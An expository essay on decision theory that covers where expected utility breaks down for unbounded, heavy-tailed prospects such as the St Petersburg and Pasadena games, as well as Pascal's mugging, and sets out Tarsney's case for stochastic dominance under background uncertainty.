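# Stochastic dominance as a decision rule when utilities are unbounded and heavy-tailed

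## When expected utility gives no answer

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, charity, government or computer program, should choose when it doesn't know for certain what its choices will bring about. The standard rule is to maximize expected utility. To apply it, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. These totals may not exist if the agent cares without limit about how much value results and gives some probability to enormous amounts of it. Without them, the rule can't rank the options. The agent can still compare options by *stochastic dominance*, which uses only their chances of reaching each level of value.

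A *prospect* (also called a gamble or lottery) is a probability distribution over numerically valued outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much it matters to the agent. The *expected utility* of a prospect is the probability-weighted sum of those numbers, or an integral if the outcomes form a continuum. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) is a lottery with a 50% chance of paying $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. If the agent's utility is the number of dollars, the expected utility is 50 + 90 + 40 = 180, so the agent should prefer the lottery to a sure $175. If its utility is the square root of that number, the expected utility is about 13.0, roughly that of a sure $170, so the agent should take the $175.

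Expected utility is always defined in a case like this, because a finite list of finite numbers has a sum. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, that sum may not exist.

### How an expectation fails

The oldest example is the St Petersburg game, which dates to a 1713 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. The chance of that is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible outcome adds 1 to the expectation, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without bound. An agent that maximizes expected winnings should therefore pay any finite fee to play, although it will win $2 half the time and no more than $4 three quarters of the time. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, follows the usual convention of calling such an expectation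 infinite, though strictly speaking the sum has no value.

Gabriel Cramér suggested in 1728 that money matters less the more of it one has. For an agent with square-root utility, the game has a finite expected utility of about 2.41, the same as a sure $5.83. But this only works for these particular prizes. If the prizes are 4ⁿ dollars instead of 2ⁿ, each term in the expected utility is 1 again. Prizes can be raised in the same way for any utility function that has no upper limit, so modern versions of the game state the prizes directly in utility. The expected utility is infinite even though every possible prize is finite.

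Infinite means can also arise outside coin games. In a Pareto distribution, a common model for large incomes and disaster losses, the chance of exceeding x is 1/xᵃ (for x of at least 1), so large values are rarer when the exponent a is higher. When a is above 1, the mean is a/(a − 1), which is 2 for an exponent of 2, 11 for 1.1 and 101 for 1.01. When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, though the total can grow very slowly as larger outcomes are included. At an exponent of exactly 1, outcomes up to a million contribute about 14 to the mean and those up to a trillion about 28, and the total grows without limit. The St Petersburg game is close to this borderline case, since the chance of winning at least 2ⁿ is 2/2ⁿ.

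A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, but many heavy-tailed distributions have finite means. A Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent 3 has a mean of 1.5. The log-normal distribution, where the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, is also heavy-tailed and has a finite mean and variance. An agent facing prospects like these can still maximize expected utility, though the answer may depend heavily on rare events. The mean becomes infinite only when the probability of exceeding x falls about as slowly as 1/x, or more slowly.

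When the tail is this heavy on both sides, the mean is undefined. The Cauchy distribution looks something like a bell curve centred on zero, but the chance of landing beyond x, in either direction, shrinks only like 1/x. The positive half contributes plus infinity to the mean and the negative half contributes minus infinity, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. Cutting off the distribution gives a finite mean, but its value depends on where the cuts are made. Cutting at −M and +M gives zero for every M, by symmetry, while cutting at −M and +2M gives a figure that approaches about 0.22 as M grows. Repeating the gamble does not help either, because the average of a thousand independent Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw.

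Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations* (2004), built a coin game with a similar defect, called the Pasadena game. The tossing is as before, but if the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The expectation is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to ln 2, about 0.69. Reordering the terms so that two negative ones follow each positive one gives half of ln 2, about 0.35. Riemann's rearrangement theorem implies that the terms can be ordered to give any total, including plus or minus infinity.

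Nover and Hájek argue that the game's value cannot depend on the order in which its payoffs are listed, even if the order of the tosses seems natural. In their story, the organizers write each payoff on its own card, drop the cards and pick them up shuffled, which does not change the game.

This is embarrassing because some of the comparisons are so easy. The Altadena game is the Pasadena game with every payoff raised by one dollar, so the Altadena player ends up a dollar ahead however the coin lands. Yet expected utility gives no reason to prefer it, since neither game has an expectation. Similarly, adding a dollar to every prize in the St Petersburg game leaves its expectation infinite, so expected utility ranks the two versions equally.

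### Why an agent might face such prospects

The St Petersburg paradox affects every option that the agent thinks has any chance of leading to the game, as Hájek and Smithson point out in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Richard Jeffrey dismissed the game on the ground that anyone who offers it is a liar, since nobody has a bank without limit. This is surely right about casinos, but an agent can doubt the offer and still give it a probability above zero. The expected utility of an option that leads to prospect A with probability p and to prospect B otherwise is p times A's expected utility plus (1 − p) times B's. If A is the St Petersburg game and B has finite expected utility, the result is infinite for every positive p, so a one-in-a-billion chance of playing ranks equal to a 99% chance. If A is instead the Pasadena game, the result is undefined for every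 positive p.

This problem also affects decisions unrelated to coin games. Suppose one option saves a thousand lives and another saves nobody, and under both there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the agent will play a Pasadena game. Neither option has an expected utility, so the rule no longer ranks saving the thousand above saving nobody. The agent could avoid this by giving every such prospect a probability of zero, but that is drastic, because an agent that updates by Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero.

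For expected utility to give no answer under an agent's ordinary uncertainty, utility must be unbounded and its distribution must have a heavy enough tail. Many moral theories allow unbounded utility. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) concentrates on totalism, the view that the value of an outcome rises in proportion to the total value of the lives it contains, with no ceiling. Uncertainty about the size of the universe is one possible source of the heavy tail. A more general source, for which there is a theorem, is the refusal to rule hypotheses out.

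De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considered an agent that acts, receives a perception, acts again, and so on forever. The agent does not know what environment it is in, and de Blanc made these assumptions about it:

- Every environment that a computer program could generate has a probability above zero.
- The probabilities do not shrink too fast. Some computable function, applied to a program's place in the list of all programs, gives a positive lower bound on the probability of the environment it generates. Giving the program in place i a weight of 1/2ⁱ satisfies this.
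- Utility depends only on the sequence of perceptions the agent receives.
- Utility is unbounded in a way a computer can verify. For any target, there is a finite run of perceptions from which a program can confirm that utility will exceed the target.

The expected utility of every policy is therefore either plus infinity or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same sense, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

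The proof uses a function B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. B is not computable, and it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. For each program that prints a number, we can construct an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far and from then on gives it perceptions worth at least that number. The construction is mechanical, so one over the environment's probability is bounded by a computable function of the program's place in the list. B exceeds that bound infinitely often, and each time it does there is an environment whose utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1. Expected utility is the sum of these products, and a series with infinitely many terms of at least 1 cannot have a finite sum. The environments give the same perceptions whatever the agent does, so the problem arises under every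 policy.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) gives an earlier and simpler version, in which the agent chooses an input to an unknown function and cares about the output. In that setting, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

In the abstract of the 2009 paper, de Blanc concedes that one assumption may be "not-so-plausible", and in the text he identifies the restriction to perceptions as the most questionable. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends but not about the family and friends themselves. The theorem does not cover an altruist who wants there to be more happy lives, seen or unseen, but such an altruist probably faces the same problem. If the agent's hypotheses describe whole worlds, and a program can list worlds with ever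 more happy lives, value should grow faster than probability shrinks, much as it does in the theorem.

De Blanc lists other ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses. It could also have an uncomputable utility function. For example, if utility is the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's perceptions, utility is unbounded, but every policy has a finite expected utility. It is hard to imagine wanting that utility function, though. Or the agent could have a bounded utility function, which de Blanc thinks may be the simplest approach.

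*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also puts conditions on utility, in this case for AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs all computable environments. It gives an example in which the agent should eventually take a certain action but always does better to wait one more step, so no policy is optimal. To guarantee an optimal policy, the paper requires utility to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make little difference. If actions and observations come from finite sets, a continuous utility function on infinite histories must be bounded, so the requirement rules out unbounded utility for such an agent.

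### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Even when every expectation is finite, unbounded utility leads to verdicts that many people find hard to accept. Wilkinson defines *fanaticism* as the thesis that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that getting V with probability ε (and otherwise nothing) is better than getting v for sure. Anyone who maximizes expected value must accept this, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever V is larger than v/ε. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria or fund speculative research that has a minute chance of making vast numbers of blissful future lives possible. If enough lives are at stake, the research has the higher expected value even at odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson still defends fanaticism, arguing that the alternatives are worse.

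Pascal's mugging shows how someone could extract money from an agent who maximizes expected utility. In the original version, Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write in ordinary notation. The number has a very short description, so an agent whose probabilities depend on description length will not find the threat improbable enough to offset its size. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. The mugger asks Pascal for a wallet worth one happy day and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance of delivery at 1 in 10 quadrillion, which makes the expected return 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. Expected utility does give an answer in this version, but it looks like the wrong one.

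There are four main responses. Dominance theory drops expectations and forbids an option only when some available alternative stochastically dominates it. Bounding utility keeps expectations but limits how much any outcome can matter. Truncation ignores outcomes below some probability, or cuts off payoffs beyond some cap, before taking the expectation. The fourth approach is to keep unbounded utility and tiny probabilities, and try to extend expected value to gambles that lack one, such as the Pasadena game.

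## First-order stochastic dominance as a complete theory of choice

Prospect A *first-order stochastically dominates* prospect B if, for every level of value, A gives at least as high a chance as B of an outcome at least that good, and for some level, A's chance is strictly higher.

Tarsney illustrates first-order stochastic dominance with two tickets for the toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails, and each pays nothing otherwise.

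| Chance of winning | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| at least $0 | 100% | 100% |
| at least $1 | 50% | 50% |
| at least $2 | 0% | 50% |

The Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, even though the Heads ticket does better if the coin lands heads. *Statewise dominance* is more demanding because it requires one option to be at least as good as the other in every state, and better in some.

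### Two equivalent definitions

If outcomes lie on a single numerical scale, A dominates B exactly when every strictly increasing, bounded utility function gives A the higher expected utility. To see why, consider a function that is 0 below some level and 1 from that level up. Its expectation is the chance of reaching that level. Any bounded increasing function can be built from such steps, so if A's chances are at least as good at every level, its expectation can't be lower. Conversely, if B had the better chance at even one level, a function that rises steeply there and hardly anywhere else would give B the higher expectation. Because the functions are bounded, the expectations exist even for the St Petersburg game.

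Dominance can therefore capture the consensus of a clearly defined group of decision makers, as Mao, Wang and Zhao (2026) describe it when they apply related rules to choosing mutual funds.

The other equivalent definition compares outcomes state by state. A's chances are at least as good as B's at every level if and only if the two prospects can be rearranged across states, without changing the probabilities of their outcomes, so that A is at least as good as B in every state. Russell calls this equivalence statistical folklore in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*. One such rearrangement draws a random percentile and gives each prospect the outcome at that percentile of its own distribution. In the ticket example, both tickets pay nothing in the lower half of the percentiles, and in the upper half the Heads ticket pays $1 and the Tails ticket pays $2.

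### Why not to choose a dominated option

This rearrangement is the basis of the main argument for respecting dominance. The argument has two premises. The first is that an option certain to turn out at least as well as another is at least as good, and the second is that options are equally good if they give the same outcomes the same probabilities. In Russell's example, Lottie can win a scooter by drawing a card. Gamble A wins on any red card, gamble B on a diamond, and gamble C on a club. A is certain to do at least as well as B, so it is at least as good. A is not certain to do at least as well as C, because the card might be a club. But B and C both offer a one-in-four chance of the scooter, so they are equally good, and A must therefore be at least as good as C. When outcomes lie on a numerical scale, the same reasoning covers every case of dominance.

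Tarsney argues that the value of an outcome should already include anything the agent cares about. This is his reply to the objection that it matters which state a prize comes in. If you would rather win nothing with a Heads ticket than win nothing with a Tails ticket, those are different outcomes with different values, and the Tails ticket no longer dominates.

The premise about states needs care when there are infinitely many states. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, imagines picking a random point on a circle. For each whole number n, positive or negative, an act pays n at the point exactly n radians counterclockwise from a fixed mark. It pays 0 everywhere else. Rotating the payoffs one radian clockwise raises the payoff at each of these points by 1 and changes nothing else. The new act is better in some states and worse in none, yet it is only a relabelling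 of the old one. Easwaran therefore bases the theory on preferring acts that are better in *every* state. First-order dominance avoids the problem because the points where the payoffs differ have a total probability of zero, so both acts have the same chance of reaching any given payoff level.

There is also a more informal argument. For any given result, the dominating option is at least as likely as the dominated one to turn out at least that good, and no more likely to turn out that bad or worse. It is hard to see what reason is left for choosing the dominated option.

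Tarsney calls the requirement never to choose a dominated option almost entirely uncontroversial, which seems fair. Even Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which departs from the standard theory to allow more kinds of risk aversion, satisfies it. The original version of prospect theory, a theory of how people actually choose, violated the requirement, which is largely why cumulative prospect theory replaced it.

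### Outcomes that cannot be compared

The requirement is more controversial for agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose someone could become a lawyer or a poet. Law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling, and the person neither prefers one career nor finds them equally good. Adding a dollar to either salary wouldn't make the person prefer that career. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) consider two gambles on a fair coin for this person, a version of Caspar Hare's (2010) *opaque sweetening* puzzle.

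| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Unsweetened | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

The sweetened gamble dominates, since it gives the same chance of each career with an extra dollar. But however the coin lands, the person will not prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome to the other's. Francis and Gustafsson call the opposing principle *Statewise Maximality*. It holds that if an agent is permitted, in every state, not to prefer one gamble's outcome to the other's, the agent is also permitted not to prefer that gamble. Miriam Schoenfield (2014) and Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014) defend versions of it. Bader (2017) sides with dominance in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*.

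One argument for Statewise Maximality is that we may defer to what we would think if we knew everything. The person won't prefer the sweetened outcome once the coin has landed, so they need not prefer the sweetened gamble now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this kind of deference fails elsewhere. Suppose one gamble gives the better of two prizes on heads and the worse on tails, and another does the reverse. You should be indifferent between the gambles now, even though you know you won't be once you see the coin.

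Another argument is that our preferences between gambles should serve our preferences between final outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson accept this, but think it supports dominance once we consider the reasons for those preferences. The unsweetened gamble gives more fulfilment on tails and the sweetened one gives more on heads, by equal amounts, so fulfilment favours neither overall. Money favours the sweetened gamble, because if law pays D dollars more than poetry, the unsweetened gamble pays D − 1 dollars more on heads and the sweetened one pays D + 1 dollars more on tails.

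They also argue for dominance more directly. Consider a fair coin toss between an apple and poison. It should not matter which of them goes with heads, and the same is true of a toss between an orange and poison. Francis and Gustafsson show that it then can't matter for a toss between an apple and an orange either, even if the agent can't compare the two. The proof uses gambles over three equally likely states:

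| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | apple | orange | poison |
| Gamble 2 | poison | orange | apple |
| Gamble 3 | orange | poison | apple |
| Gamble 4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble swaps the poison in the one above it with a piece of fruit and leaves the other state unchanged. By the *sure-thing principle*, the agent should ignore states where two gambles have the same outcome, so it should be indifferent at each step. If indifference is transitive, it should also be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4, which differ only in that the apple and orange have changed places. In the career case, the agent can likewise swap the two careers in the unsweetened gamble at no loss, and the sweetened gamble is then a dollar better on both heads and tails.

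A third response is that the outcomes are in fact comparable. *Share the Sugar* (2024) argues for this from two principles that resemble dominance. One is that a lottery can't be better than another if none of its possible outcomes is better than any of the other's. Francis and Gustafsson reject a closely related principle about preferences. Suppose a job offers a choice between $160,000 with 35 days of vacation and a mystery package that is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and vacation linearly could prefer the first offer to the mystery package without preferring it to either of the two possible packages. Those preferences look reasonable to me only if money and vacation are hard to compare, which *Share the Sugar* disputes.

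Even if dominance gives the right answer here, its simple definition does not always work when outcomes are incomparable. In Russell's counterexample, Inga wants good coffee and a relaxed atmosphere but can't compare the two. One café offers both with probability 2/3 and neither with probability 1/3. The other is equally likely to offer both, only the coffee, or only the atmosphere. For any given outcome, the first café has at least as high a chance of giving her something at least as good, and it has a higher chance of offering both, so it dominates on the simple definition. Yet only the first café risks giving her neither, which could be far worse than missing one of the two. The simple definition can also fail with infinite values. Russell describes a case with uncountably many circles of Heaven and Hell, where certain Hell passes the simple test for being at least as good as certain Heaven.

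Russell's corrected definition requires that we can pair up the possible outcomes of A and B, respecting their probabilities, so that A's outcome is at least as good in every pair. Inga's first café fails because its one-in-three chance of neither can't be paired with anything as bad. The sweetened career gamble passes because we can pair each career with the same career plus a dollar. On an ordinary numerical scale, the corrected and simple definitions agree.

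### From a requirement to a complete theory

Almost everyone accepts that an agent should not choose a dominated option. Dominance theory makes this the only requirement, so an option is permissible if and only if no available option dominates it. Tarsney calls this "radically revisionary" and knows of only one earlier advocate, Charles Manski (2011). When every option has a finite expected utility, a dominating option has a higher expected utility than the option it dominates, so dominance theory permits everything that maximizing expected utility does and usually more. When expectations are infinite or undefined, dominance theory can be stricter.

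Tarsney works through several such cases, including variants of Pascal's Wager in which some outcomes are infinitely good or bad. The payoffs below are in units of value.

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Expected utility | Dominance theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 100 | St Petersburg | requires option 2 | permits either |
| St Petersburg | St Petersburg + 1 | ranks them equally | requires option 2 |
| Sure 100 | Pasadena | no ranking | permits either |
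| Pasadena | Altadena | no ranking | requires option 2 |
| Sure 10 | 99%: 9; 1%: +∞ | requires option 2 | permits either |
| Sure 10 | 99%: 10; 1%: +∞ | requires option 2 | requires option 2 |
| 99%: 10; 1%: +∞ | 90%: 10; 10%: +∞ | ranks them equally | requires option 2 |
| 9%: −∞; 90%: 9; 1%: +∞ | 1%: −∞; 90%: 9; 9%: +∞ | no ranking | requires option 2 |

Neither the St Petersburg game nor a sure 100 dominates the other, because each has the better chance of reaching some level. The game has only a 1 in 64 chance of paying 100 or more, but when it does, it pays at least 128. Adding 1 to every prize in the game produces one that dominates the original. The change raises the chance of getting at least 3 from 50% to 100% and the chance of getting at least 5 from 25% to 50%, and it never lowers the chance of reaching any level. The dominance holds even if the agent would play the two versions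 with different coins. The Altadena game, which adds 1 to every prize in the Pasadena game, dominates it for the same reason.

In the Wager cases, dominance theory treats an infinite payoff as the best or worst possible level. An agent may therefore refuse to give up anything for a 1% chance of infinite value, but must take the chance if doing so requires no sacrifice. It must also prefer a 10% chance to a 1% chance, other things being equal. The theory doesn't need numerical values, because an agent that can only rank outcomes as good, better and best can still compare its chances of reaching each rank.

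Dominance theory also handles cases where the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of playing a Pasadena game whatever they do. Saving a thousand lives still dominates saving nobody, because the chance of the game adds the same amount to each option's probability of reaching any given level of value.

Lauwers and Vallentyne (2016) object to using dominance for games like the St Petersburg game. Take two St Petersburg games linked so that whenever one pays its minimum of 2, the other pays more. The average of their payoffs is then 3 with probability 1/2, 5 with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, and so on. This is the St Petersburg game plus 1, so the average dominates both games. As Tarsney reads the objection, it is implausible that an average could be better than both of the things averaged. Tarsney replies that this intuition comes from finite cases and does not carry over to infinite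 ones. I think the reply is right, given that options with the same probabilities of the same payoffs are equally good. To keep the intuition, we would have to give up that premise or deny that adding 1 to every prize improves the game.

One can accept many of these verdicts without accepting the whole theory. *Infinite Ethics 101* (Sempere 2022) recommends dominance as a backup for when expected values fail. In its example, two games have infinite expectations, but the second dominates because it is twice as likely as the first to pay at least 2, at least 4, at least 8 and so on. This compromise is natural but may not help much. If every option carries some tiny chance of a Pasadena game, expected values always fail and the agent has to rely on dominance alone.

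### What dominance theory permits

The theory permits too much, at least when the agent is uncertain only about the direct results of its choice. Suppose an agent can save 10 lives for sure or take a 99% chance of saving 1,000. Neither option dominates, because the sure option is more likely to save at least 10 lives and the gamble is more likely to save at least 11. The theory therefore allows the agent to save the 10, even though the gamble would save 990 on average. It also allows the agent to be reckless, for example by passing up saving 1,000 lives for sure to take a 1% chance of saving 1,001.

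The same problem arises with prices. The St Petersburg game never pays less than 2, so an agent should play if the price is 2 or less. At any higher price, the theory permits both playing and refusing, so an agent may turn down the game at a price of 3 or pay a million for it.

Tarsney points out that standard expected utility theory can be just as permissive. Its usual foundation, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, requires an agent to maximize the expectation of some utility function, but that function need not be the number of lives saved and could be almost flat above 10 lives. In any single choice between two prospects like these, the axioms rule out only a dominated option.

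The axioms, however, require choices to be consistent with one another. Suppose an agent takes the sure 10 lives over a 99% chance of 1,000, but takes a 50% chance of 1,000 over a 51% chance of 10. If saving nobody has utility 0, the first choice means that 10 lives have more than 0.99 times the utility of 1,000, and the second means that 1,000 lives have more than 1.02 times the utility of 10. These can't both be true, since 0.99 times 1.02 is more than 1. Dominance theory permits each choice, but the sure-thing principle, combined with dominance and transitivity, rules out the pair. Someone who uses Francis and Gustafsson's argument to defend dominance has therefore accepted a stronger requirement than dominance theory imposes.

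Easwaran shows what must be added to dominance to recover expected utility. Dominance doesn't rank a sure 1 against a coin toss that pays 3 on heads and 0 on tails. Suppose an agent should also be indifferent to adding an amount in one set of states and subtracting the same amount in another, equally likely set. We can then move 1.5 from heads to tails, which turns the toss into a sure 1.5, and that is better than a sure 1. With enough exchanges of this kind, dominance agrees with expected utility in every comparison of prospects with finite expectations. The extra principle depends on the sizes of gains and losses, whereas dominance depends only on the order of outcomes.

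Tarsney proposes, without adding such a principle, that real agents are also uncertain about value their choice doesn't affect, and that this background uncertainty can make the gamble with the higher expected value dominant.

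## How background uncertainty gives dominance more to say

An investor choosing a retirement fund will end up with the value of the fund plus everything else they own, and they are unsure about both. Tarsney divides the payoff of any option in the same way, into a *simple payoff* from the option itself and a *background payoff* that the agent gets whatever it chooses. If the agent cares about the total amount of good in the world, the background includes every life its choice does not affect. Background uncertainty is a probability distribution over the background payoff, and it must be independent both of the choice and of how the chosen option turns out. Dominance theory compares options by their total payoff, which is the sum of the two parts.

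### How noise makes a gamble dominant

When considered alone, a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or lose one neither dominates doing nothing nor is dominated by it. The gamble is more likely to yield at least 2, while doing nothing is more likely to yield at least 0. If an uncertain background payoff is added to both options, dominance depends on how likely each is to bring the total to at least x, for every x.

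- If the background is below x by 2 or less, winning the gamble brings the total up to x, which doing nothing would have missed. This adds half the probability of that interval to the gamble's chance of reaching x.
- If the background is at x or less than 1 above it, losing the gamble brings the total below x, which doing nothing would have reached. This subtracts half the probability of that interval.
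- Anywhere else, the gamble makes no difference to whether the total reaches x.

The gamble is therefore more likely to reach x if the background is more likely to fall in the interval of width 2 below x than in the interval of width 1 above x. If this is true for every x, the gamble dominates.

Suppose the background distribution has a single peak. When x is above the peak, the lower interval is wider and has the higher density, so the condition holds. When x is far below the peak, the upper interval has the higher density but is only half as wide. The condition still holds if the density never changes by more than a factor of 2 over a distance of 3, the combined length of the two intervals.

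The *Laplace distribution* makes this easy to check. Its density is proportional to e^(−|x|/ρ), so it falls exponentially on both sides of the centre, and a larger scale ρ means a wider spread. Over a distance of 3, the density changes by a factor of at most e^(3/ρ), which is below 2 when ρ is above 4.33. An exact calculation for the two intervals shows that any scale above about 2.08 is enough.

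Some kinds of background noise never make this gamble stochastically dominate doing nothing. If the background is bounded, the gamble's worst possible total is 1 lower than that of doing nothing, so doing nothing is certain to reach some level that the gamble might miss. A normal distribution also fails, however wide it is. Its density falls proportionally faster the further it is from the centre, and far enough down, the narrow interval above x becomes more probable than the wide one below. Tarsney therefore assumes *large tails*, his term for a density whose proportional rate of change has a finite upper limit. In practice, this means tails that are exponential or heavier.

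Cauchy noise meets this condition. It makes the expected total payoff undefined for every option with finite simple payoffs, so expected utility can't rank the gamble against doing nothing. Stochastic dominance can still compare them, because it uses only the chance of reaching each total, which is still defined. In an example that Tarsney plots, with Cauchy noise of scale 10, the gamble has a higher chance than doing nothing of reaching any given total, so it dominates.

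### Tarsney's two theorems

For options A and B, let Δ(x) be A's chance of a simple payoff of at least x minus B's chance. A's upside, U, is the area between Δ and zero where Δ is positive, and its downside, D, is the area where Δ is negative. U − D is A's expected simple payoff minus B's. When A is the gamble and B is doing nothing, Δ is −1/2 between −1 and 0 and +1/2 between 0 and 2, so D is 1/2 and U is 1.

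The *Upper Bound Theorem* gives a sufficient condition for dominance. Let r be the largest ratio between the background densities at any two points no farther apart than the width of the payoff range where Δ is nonzero. If U/D is greater than r, A dominates B.

We can prove this by writing A's advantage in reaching a total x as ∫ β(y)Δ(x − y) dy, where β is the background density. The integral weights each value of Δ by a background density. If m is the smallest weight on a nonzero value of Δ, the largest such weight is at most rm. The upside then adds at least mU and the downside subtracts at most rmD, so the advantage is positive at every total if U is greater than rD.

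Large tails guarantee that r is finite, and stretching the background brings r down towards 1. Any option with the higher expected simple payoff therefore dominates if the background is spread out enough. Tarsney measures the spread by the *interquartile range*, the width of the middle half of the distribution. If this is ten times the range of simple payoffs, r is about 1.15 for Laplace noise and 1.22 for Cauchy noise, so an upside about 22% larger than the downside is enough for dominance in either case.

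The *Lower Bound Theorem* gives a necessary condition for A to dominate B. The maximum of Δ must exceed the largest loss that the downside causes at any total. The loss at x is ∫ β(y)Δ⁻(x − y) dy, where Δ⁻ is the size of Δ where it is negative and zero elsewhere. The condition follows because dominance requires the upside's gain to be at least as large as the loss at every total. That gain is a weighted average of values no larger than the maximum of Δ, and for finite payoffs it is strictly below that maximum.

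This limits the influence of tiny probabilities. Suppose we repeatedly make the prize ten times larger and its probability ten times smaller. The expected payoff and the downside stay the same, but the maximum of Δ shrinks towards zero, so A eventually stops dominating. In any choice where A has a downside, there is a probability below which no prize can make A dominant, and an agent may refuse a mugger whose promise it thinks is less likely than that to be kept.

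Both theorems assume that each option has finitely many possible simple payoffs, all finite. They don't require the background to have a mean. In the 2020 version of the paper, Tarsney renames them the Sufficiency Theorem and the Necessity Theorem.

### From a higher mean to dominance

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, discovered the same phenomenon independently. They prove that if X and Y have finite means and X has the higher mean, there is some independent noise Z for which X + Z dominates Y + Z. The payoffs of X and Y can be unbounded above and below, but the requirement of finite means excludes the St Petersburg game.

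The noise in this theorem is chosen for the particular pair of gambles. For any finite list of gambles with different means, a single noise distribution can work for every pair, provided all the gambles' moments (the averages of their powers) are finite. Adding more independent noise never undoes dominance. The converse of the theorem also holds, so no independent noise, even noise without a mean, can make X dominate Y if X's mean is lower than or equal to Y's. When simple payoffs have finite means, dominance can therefore leave two options unranked but can't reverse the order of their means.

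For the proof, let F_X(t) be the chance that X is at most t, and define F_Y(t) similarly. The area under F_Y − F_X is the mean of X minus the mean of Y, which is positive. Dividing F_Y − F_X by this difference in means gives a curve with total area 1, like a probability density except that it may be negative in places. By a lemma of Ruzsa and Székely, there is a probability distribution such that averaging the curve over random shifts drawn from it gives a true density. Let the noise Z have this distribution. The averaged curve is then F_{Y+Z} − F_{X+Z} divided by the difference in means. Since it is nowhere negative, Y + Z is at least as likely as X + Z to fall at or below any level, so X + Z dominates Y + Z.

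The construction needs very little weight in the tails. The noise is a normal variable plus a random number of extra terms, and that number is usually zero. For a coin toss that wins $12 or loses $10, Pomatto and colleagues find that noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 makes the toss dominate doing nothing. About 99% of that noise distribution is a normal curve. For gambles that pay between −$10 and $10 and have means at least $1 apart, a single noise distribution with a standard deviation of at most $3,000 works for every pair.

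Smaller figures than these can be enough. For the $12 toss, Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about $85 is enough, because its tails are exponential throughout. Pomatto and colleagues also prove a parallel result for second-order dominance between gambles with equal means and different variances.

### How close dominance comes to expected value

To see how strict the requirement is, Tarsney considers a gamble that loses one life with probability 0.5, saves v lives with probability p, and otherwise does nothing. The background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of about 166.9, which puts 95% of the probability between −500 and 500 lives. This is very little uncertainty for an agent who cares about the whole world.

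By the interval argument, the gamble dominates doing nothing if p times the chance that the background is within v below x exceeds 0.5 times the chance that it is within 1 above x, for every x. With Laplace noise this is hardest to satisfy well below the centre, where it becomes

p > 0.5 × (e^(1/ρ) − 1) / (1 − e^(−v/ρ)).

The table shows how probable the prize must be. The Cauchy noise has a scale of about 39.35, which gives it the same 95% interval.

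| Prize | Higher expected value | Dominance, Laplace noise | Dominance, Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | above 0.25 | above 0.25226 | above 0.25969 |
| 2,000 lives | above 0.00025 | above 0.0030047 | above 0.009452 |

Dominance is almost as demanding as expected value for the small prize, but for the large one it leaves a wide range of probabilities at which the agent may either take the gamble or decline it. Under Laplace noise, the agent must take the large-prize gamble only when its expected gain reaches about 6 lives, against an expected loss of half a life.

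A larger prize would hardly change the probability required for dominance, because the denominator is already close to 1. Even an infinite prize would need a probability of about 0.0030. The two theorems are much less precise here. The Lower Bound Theorem rules out dominance only for probabilities up to about 0.0015, and the Upper Bound Theorem can't establish dominance at any probability, because r is about 160,000.

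(The 2019 version of the paper misprints the chance of the zero outcome in the second gamble as 1 − p. It should be 0.5 − p, as in the 2020 version, which however limits p to 0.0005, too low for its own threshold.)

Tarsney points out that heavier tails make the conditions slightly more demanding in these examples. This seems to be because the Cauchy background is more concentrated in the middle, so losing one life causes a larger drop in the chance of reaching nearby totals. The Cauchy and Laplace distributions have the same 95% interval, but the middle half of the Cauchy is about 79 lives wide, compared with 231 for the Laplace.

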